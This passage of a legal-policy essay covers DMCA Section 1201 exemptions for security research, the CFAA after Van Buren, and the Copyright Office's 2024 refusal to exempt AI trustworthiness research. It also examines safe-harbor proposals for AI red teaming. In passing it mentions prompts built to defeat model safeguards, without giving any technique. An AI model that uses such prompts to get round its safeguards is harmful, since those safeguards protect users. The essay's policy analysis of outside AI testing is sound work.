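She kept the other conditions because, in her view, the researchers had not shown that those conditions caused any harm. The Justice Department's computer-crime section had influenced the debate with a letter sent after the hearings. The section supported removing the limit to consumer devices and did not object to removing the phrase "any applicable law", but it wanted the rule to keep naming the CFAA.

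### Van Buren and the 2021 rule

In June 2021 the Supreme Court settled much of the dispute that had worried Matwyshyn. Nathan Van Buren, a Georgia police sergeant, had taken money to look up a license plate in a law-enforcement database. He had valid access, but department policy limited it to police work. In *Van Buren v. United States* the Court held that he had not exceeded his authorized access. A person exceeds authorized access by entering parts of a computer that are off limits to them, such as particular files or folders, not by using parts they may enter for a forbidden purpose.

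So a researcher with proper access to a system does not commit this crime merely by breaking a rule about how to use it. But in a footnote the Court left open whether a contract or policy, and not only a technical barrier, can put part of a computer off limits. A company whose terms bar researchers from a system altogether can therefore still argue that researchers who access it commit the crime.

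In October 2021, the Copyright Office dropped the condition that research comply with other laws. Two petitions had sought to loosen the exemption further, and six parties opposed them at least in part. According to the Federal Register's *Exemption to Prohibition on Circumvention of Copyright Protection Systems for Access Control* (2021), the Register of Copyrights replaced the condition with a statement that the exemption is not a safe harbor from liability under other laws. This time the Justice Department supported the change. The new text still mentions the CFAA, but only as a warning. The security firm Rapid7 (2021), which had proposed the new language, called it "a helpful reminder that other laws may still apply". NTIA had suggested roughly the same change in 2015.

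The Register refused the other requests. She kept the limits on access and use because she lacked specific evidence that they caused harm, and she kept the requirement of lawful acquisition. She also declined to mention privacy research by name, reasoning that the exemption already covered all kinds of security flaws. That refusal did not harm researchers, because her reasoning put a broad reading of the exemption on record.

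In May 2022 the Justice Department used the exemption's wording in a policy telling federal prosecutors not to bring CFAA charges over good-faith security research. Duo's *DoJ Will Not Prosecute Good Faith Hackers Under CFAA* describes the policy, which protects work done in a manner "designed to avoid any harm to individuals or the public", words the Copyright Office had used since 2015. The policy reassures researchers more than Van Buren does when a contract bars access. But it is only guidance, which a later administration can withdraw, and it does not bind state prosecutors or companies.

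### The 2024 rule and the 2027 cycle

The next rule, the U.S. Copyright Office's *Exemption to Prohibition on Circumvention of Copyright Protection Systems for Access Control* (2024), left the security exemption unchanged from 2021. The debate in 2024 was about a separate request to exempt research on AI systems.

The exemption now looks fairly safe until 2030. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* reports that on 28 October 2026 the Office announced it had reviewed 43 renewal petitions and that the Register intended to recommend renewing every current exemption except the one for repairing medical devices. Supporters of that exemption must argue for it again because it drew meaningful opposition. The first comments on new and disputed exemptions are due on 7 December 2026, opposition comments on 22 February 2027 and replies on 22 March. Once the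 Librarian of Congress adopts them, the renewed exemptions would run from October 2027 to October 2030.

### What researchers still risk

A researcher who meets every condition of the exemption can still get into legal trouble. The ban on trafficking still applies to anyone who supplies circumvention tools. Whatever the Justice Department's policy on prosecution, the CFAA lets a company sue over unauthorized access if it has suffered enough loss, usually at least $5,000 in a year. States also have their own computer-crime laws. Park and Albert (2024), in *A Researcher’s Guide to Some Legal Risks of Security Research*, treat contract law as a further area of risk, and the exemption doesn't override a license that forbids reverse engineering. A federal appeals court enforced such a clause in *Bowers v. Baystate* (2003). *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research* (2025)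 identifies fraud law as another risk, because some research methods involve deception.

The best recent evidence of how these risks affect people is *Sticking their heads out above the parapets* (Park and Thomas, 2026), a study based on interviews with 36 researchers who had run into legal risks in the United States or Britain. The researchers described 130 projects and incidents over more than three decades. The study also drew on eight professionals, including lawyers, who had together supported thousands of researchers.

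Pisaniello, Park and Thomas (2026) report in *The Legal Risks That Chill Good-Faith Security Research* that participants mentioned contract law far more often than anything else, followed by the CFAA, the DMCA, defamation, Britain's Computer Misuse Act and fraud. Some researchers had abandoned projects or avoided whole fields. Others "stockpiled" flaws, finding them but telling nobody for fear of the consequences. One of these researchers seriously considered an offer of a large sum for the stockpile and their silence but, by their own account, did not sell.

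That story is relevant to a weak point in Matwyshyn's case, her 2015 suggestion that legal risk might lead researchers to sell flaws. The study now provides an example of someone who kept flaws secret out of legal fear and then received an offer, but no example of a sale.

The interviews also help answer Regan Smith's question of whether an exemption can stop baseless threats. One lawyer said that vendors often back down as soon as a lawyer appears for the researcher. This supports Matwyshyn's view that a clear reply can end a dispute early, but it also suggests that having a lawyer matters at least as much as having a rule to cite. University lawyers did not always help, because they represent the institution, and participants' experiences with them were more negative than positive overall.

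The study doesn't isolate the effect of Section 1201. Participants said that the exemption did not always remove their worries, but their accounts involve several laws and two countries, and cover decades before the exemption as well as the years since. Everyone interviewed as a researcher had already experienced some legal risk, so the study cannot show how common such trouble is. Pisaniello and colleagues caution that their data do not allow quantitative comparisons. Still, the prominence of contracts suggests that even a perfect exemption from Section 1201 would leave much of the fear in place.

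### Proposals for a broader law

Matwyshyn has argued for changes well beyond copyright. In "CYBER!", a 2017 article in the *BYU Law Review*, she criticized security policy that relies on deterring attackers and sharing information about threats. Her central idea is "reciprocal security vulnerability," which means that the government and private companies depend on each other's systems, so a weakness in one endangers the other. She proposed that policy put defense first and build up the means of watching for flaws. Matwyshyn and colleagues had made a simpler version of this argument to the Copyright Office in June 2015, just after hackers had stolen records from the federal Office of Personnel Management. They said that agencies need researchers' findings to decide which products to buy. In "Broken" (2019), Matwyshyn and the legal scholar Stephanie Pell argued for rebuilding the CFAA itself.

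A more modest idea is for Congress to write a safe harbor for researchers into statute. The safe harbor could block private CFAA suits and protect the sharing of tools, and researchers would not have to defend it every three years. Pallante thought in 2015 that Congress, or the agencies responsible for safety, should write the rules for security research.

Critics object that a safe harbor of this kind with detailed duties about notice, timing and record-keeping can leave researchers unprotected over a technicality, while one that requires only good faith lets criminals claim to have been doing research. The FDA raised the second problem in 2015, when it told the Copyright Office that regulators would struggle to distinguish good-faith researchers from malevolent outsiders.

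The exemption's history supports the worry about intricacy, because the Office attached many conditions to the 2015 version and then removed some of them over the next six years. The worry about laxity is harder to judge. Nobody meaningfully opposed renewing the looser version in 2026, which is mildly encouraging. But the exemption has never protected anyone from the CFAA, so its record is little evidence of what would happen if Congress created a safe harbor from that law too.

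## The 2024 request to protect research on AI systems

Jonathan Weiss began the attempt to extend the security exemption to AI in 2023, when he petitioned the Copyright Office to let researchers bypass digital locks on generative AI models to study bias in them. Matwyshyn did not lead the attempt, so the arguments of those who did are not evidence of her views.

His supporters, the Hacking Policy Council (a coalition of technology and security companies) and a group of academics, wanted a broader exemption than he did, one that would cover AI trustworthiness research. This means testing AI systems for bias, discrimination and other harmful outputs that are not security flaws in the usual sense. The transcript of the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Public Hearing Class 4* (2024) shows Harley Geiger appearing for the council and Shayne Longpre, a doctoral student at MIT, for the academics.

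They needed a new exemption because the existing one covers only the search for security flaws. A bank's chatbot has a security flaw if a stranger can trick it into revealing customers' records. But if the chatbot steers Black applicants toward smaller loans, nobody has broken in, and the software may be running as its makers built it. A researcher who bypassed a digital lock to study that bias could not count on the security exemption.

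The government mostly supported the request. The Justice Department favored extending the protections for security research to people who look for safety problems in AI models, according to HackerOne (2024), a bug bounty company that had campaigned for the change. Senator Mark Warner of Virginia wrote to the Office to support extending the existing exemption to research on bias and other harmful outputs. NTIA supported an exemption similar to the one for security research, according to Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout*.

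Copyright owners objected that the proposal was too broad and that its supporters had not shown that Section 1201 was stopping the research. At the hearing, Michael Ayers spoke against it on behalf of AACS, which licenses the encryption on Blu-ray discs. Many home devices now contain some AI, and AACS presumably feared that people would use a loosely worded exemption as an excuse to open a disc player.

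### Why the Register refused

Shira Perlmutter, the Register of Copyrights, recommended refusing the exemption in October 2024, mainly because she found that Section 1201 did not cause the harms supporters described. She wrote that those harms "arise from third-party control of online platforms", and under the rules of the proceeding, harm from other causes does not count. A company that runs a chatbot on its own servers can restrict or ban a user whether or not the DMCA exists.

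HackerOne's *A Partial Victory for AI Researchers* says the decision rested partly on a lack of proof that Section 1201 significantly deterred people from testing AI systems.

The supporters' writing largely supports Perlmutter's view. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, published the month before the hearing, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) blamed AI companies' terms of service and how the companies enforced them. ("Red teaming" means probing a system as an adversary would.) Researchers feared losing their accounts as well as being sued. Midjourney, which makes an image generator, had already banned one of the coauthors, the film artist Reid Southen, after he showed that its model could produce near-copies of film stills. It then banned the new accounts he opened.

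Perlmutter also thought that several common testing methods probably do not circumvent an access control. These methods generally involve prompting a model through the same interface that customers use, sometimes with prompts designed to get past its safeguards. These safeguards limit the model's output but do not block access to a copyrighted program the way encryption does.

Geiger's side could therefore claim some benefit from the refusal. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* welcomed the Register's reading but noted that it is not an exemption. The Register's opinion does not bind a court, but a developer that sued over a prompt would have to explain why the Copyright Office had misunderstood the statute it administers.

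NTIA's support did not change the result. Suzy Wilson, general counsel of the U.S. Copyright Office, told reporters that NTIA tends to approach these questions as policy, while the Office asks what Section 1201 authorizes it to do. The Office had made the same distinction in its recommendation, saying that a refusal was not a judgment on the value of the activity. It added that Congress could act and that petitioners could return in the next proceeding with more evidence.

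The Copyright Office has rejected NTIA's advice before and later adopted it, as it did when it dropped the CFAA condition in 2021. But to win this exemption, supporters would need to find researchers who had been stopped by a digital lock, because more stories of closed accounts would not be enough.

### A chatbot on the developer's servers

Suppose a researcher pays for an account with a chatbot that runs on its developer's servers. She asks it to assess 2,000 rental applications. They come in matched pairs that differ only in the applicant's name, which suggests a Black applicant in one and a white applicant in the other. The chatbot rates the applications with names suggesting a white applicant higher. A few days later, the developer notices the unusual traffic and closes her account.

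Section 1201 is the smallest of the researcher's problems. She probably did not circumvent anything under Perlmutter's reading, because she logged in with her own password and typed questions into a box the developer provided for that purpose. She did not decrypt anything, and the model stayed on the developer's servers.

Her position would be weaker if she had bypassed a technical barrier, such as a system for detecting automated requests. Companies have begun to argue that Section 1201 protects such barriers. Google made this argument when it sued SerpApi, which collects Google's search results and supplies them to others. Techdirt's *dmca 1201* coverage reports that a judge dismissed the suit in July 2026 but left Google free to refile. The dismissal is mildly good news for researchers, but it does little to settle what counts as an access control on a hosted service.

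The CFAA matters more, especially after the ban. While the account was open, she had permission to use the chatbot, and under *Van Buren* she did not commit a crime just by using it for a purpose the developer disliked. An earlier case, *Sandvig v. Barr*, was closer to her situation. Academics wanted to open fake accounts on hiring websites to test them for discrimination, and a federal judge in Washington concluded in 2020 that breaking a public website's terms of service would not by itself violate the CFAA.

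A researcher who opens a second account after the developer has told her to stay away has a weaker defense under the CFAA. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), a federal appeals court in California held that Power Ventures violated the CFAA when it kept accessing Facebook after receiving a letter telling it to stop. Power Ventures was running a commercial service, not doing research, but the court's reasoning about withdrawn permission did not depend on that.

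The Justice Department's promise not to prosecute good-faith security research may not help her either, since she was not looking for a security flaw. In April 2024, HackerOne asked the Department to consider a similar policy for AI testing in its *Request to Develop a Charging Policy under the CFAA* (2024). Even a generous policy would not stop the developer from suing.

The remaining obstacle is the terms of service, which ended her project. Developers' terms commonly forbid automated querying or attempts to get around safeguards, and they let the developer suspend an account. The developer could sue her for breach of contract, but it has little reason to when it can suspend her account and end the research for free, without having to persuade a judge.

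If Perlmutter had granted the exemption, the researcher would have gained a defense to a claim that nobody had made. She might not have gained this defense if the AI exemption had copied the security exemption's condition for computers a researcher has not acquired. Under that condition, she would have needed the developer's permission to test a hosted chatbot.

### A model on a device the researcher owns

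Suppose the same researcher buys a home assistant that stores a small language model in encrypted form. She can ask it a few questions aloud without bypassing the encryption. But to test it on her 2,000 applications, or to find out whether the bias comes from the model or from a filter added later, she needs to extract the software and run it on her own computer.

This time Section 1201 is a serious obstacle, because she has to decrypt the software. Whether she has a defense depends on her purpose. The security exemption applies if she is looking for a way to hijack the microphone and meets the exemption's other conditions, but it probably does not apply if she is looking for racial bias. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy reached the same conclusion about breaking encryption for AI research unrelated to security.

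It is unsettled whether copyright protects a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, because no human author chose them. If it does not, a lock that guards only the weights might fall outside Section 1201, which would help Matwyshyn's case. In practice, the same lock usually also guards ordinary program code, which copyright does protect.

The other two risks are smaller. The researcher owns the device, so she should not face liability under the CFAA as long as she stays off the maker's servers. If the license forbids reverse engineering, the maker could sue her for breaching it. Unlike the chatbot's developer, though, the maker can't cut off her access, because the model is already running in her lab.

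An exemption would therefore have helped researchers in the second case but made almost no difference in the first. Perlmutter could have granted one for locked devices alone. In the same proceeding, she rejected a broad exemption for repairing commercial and industrial equipment but recommended a narrow one for machines that prepare food in shops and restaurants. The AI supporters would have needed a comparable record for a narrow class, with named devices and projects that encryption had stopped. Such cases may have been scarce in 2024, because the best-known chatbots ran on their developers' servers and the models that anyone could download were not locked.

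### What carries over from the 2015 proposal

Matwyshyn's group designed its disclosure terms for locks, cars and radios, but some of them would suit an AI developer. The developer could adopt the front door, a public channel for reporting flaws, and would only have to say that it accepts reports of discriminatory or dangerous outputs as well as security bugs. The duties to name responsible staff and to acknowledge each report within seven days would work too.

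A channel for reporting problems with AI systems raises a new question about which company should run it. A bank's chatbot may run on one company's model, with instructions from the bank and a filter from a third firm. A researcher sees only the chatbot's answers and can't tell which of the three caused a problem.

A standard report form also transfers fairly easily to AI, and Longpre and colleagues proposed one in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025). The person reporting a flaw identifies the system and its version, describes the flaw, lists which of the developer's policies it violates, and estimates how severe it is and how often it is likely to occur.

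That last item covers the details a vendor needs to reproduce a flaw, which is the part of the 2015 proposal that fits AI least well. The master-key weakness that Matt Blaze found in 2003 could be reproduced every time, but a chatbot can give different answers to the same question, and the developer may replace the model before anyone reads the report. Discrimination is even harder to reproduce from a single example, because any one low score might have an innocent explanation. In the rental test, the evidence is the gap between two averages, so the researcher would have to send the full set of applications, the dates and settings, the number of runs and her scoring method.

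The software companies' best argument in 2015 was that publishing a flaw before it is patched helps criminals. Evidence that a chatbot favors white tenants gives criminals little to use, so there is less reason to make the researcher wait to publish it. A prompt that defeats a model's safeguards is more like an unpatched software flaw, and may be worse, because the same prompt sometimes works on several companies' models. Warning all of those companies creates the risk of a leak that Matthew Green described in connection with Heartbleed. The 2025 paper suggests a shared center to pass reports to every affected developer, which would save the researcher work but would not remove that risk.

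Limb (b) of the 2015 text put some pressure on a lock maker that used the DMCA to frighten people, because the company could lose a Section 1201 claim if it neglected its duties. That incentive does not work for hosted AI, because a chatbot company can still close a researcher's account after losing every possible claim under Section 1201.

### Promises from AI companies

Since the companies control the accounts, researchers have asked them for protection directly. In a 2024 paper, Longpre and colleagues proposed that developers make two promises. Under a legal safe harbor, a developer would not sue over good-faith research, and under a technical safe harbor, it would not suspend accounts used for that research. To keep ordinary abusers from claiming the protection, a developer could let universities or other trusted bodies vouch for researchers, or it could give suspended users a fair appeal.

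In return, the researchers would commit to preserving privacy and to avoiding harm to users or disruption to the business, according to a companion article, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*. The company would have to keep its own commitments even if the findings embarrassed it.

The technical half is more useful because only it would have helped with the rental test. It is also harder to run, because a developer cannot easily tell whether someone asking for dangerous instructions is a researcher or a criminal. Using universities as gatekeepers helps, but it would leave out independent testers like Southen.

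More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter in support in March 2024, according to Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*. The same brief found that none of the seven leading developers it examined offered comprehensive protection for outside research on their systems. The 2025 paper widened the request by calling on developers to run disclosure programs for all kinds of flaws, with legal safe harbors. It also set out rules of conduct for people who report flaws.

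Developers have more often offered bounties, which protect researchers less. In August 2024 Anthropic invited selected researchers to look for ways around the safeguards on an unreleased system. In 2025 OpenAI ran a bounty on biological risks that required testers to apply and sign a nondisclosure agreement. These programs may well catch dangerous flaws, but they let the company choose who tests and what they test for, and neither covered discrimination. An agreement not to publish also defeats much of the purpose of independent research.

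HackerOne published a model promise, the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, in January 2026. A company that adopts it agrees to treat good-faith AI testing as authorized, to refrain from legal action and to make limited exceptions to terms of service that would forbid the work. The authorization answers the CFAA claim and probably the Section 1201 claim too, while the exceptions to the terms might keep a researcher's account open.

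The scheme binds only companies that adopt it, and only for systems they control. The companies most likely to threaten researchers are probably less willing than others to adopt it. HackerOne also has a commercial reason to promote a voluntary standard companies will find comfortable, because it sells them vulnerability-reporting services.

### AI research in the 2027 cycle

Anyone taking up Perlmutter's invitation to try again in the current proceeding had to petition for a new exemption by 24 August 2026, according to the U.S. Copyright Office. In October the Office sorted the petitions into ten proposed classes. Gayed (2026), in *The Copyright Office Renewed Every Repair Exemption but One*, an investor newsletter, names six of them, which concern captioning, disc playback, tracking software on smart TVs, repair and, in two classes, video games. None of those six would protect AI trustworthiness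 research, but Gayed does not name the other four.

In the October notice, the Office did take a position on a different kind of AI research. Two existing exemptions let academic researchers at nonprofit institutions break the digital locks on films and e-books to analyze large collections of them by computer. When a publishers' association raised concerns about renewing these exemptions, the Office replied that they already permit circumvention "to compile AI model training data sets". A university researcher who meets the conditions may therefore decrypt books to train a model, but still has no exemption for decrypting a commercial model to find out whether it discriminates.

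If none of the four remaining classes covers that work, its supporters will have to wait for the next proceeding. Any exemption they won there would normally begin in October 2030.
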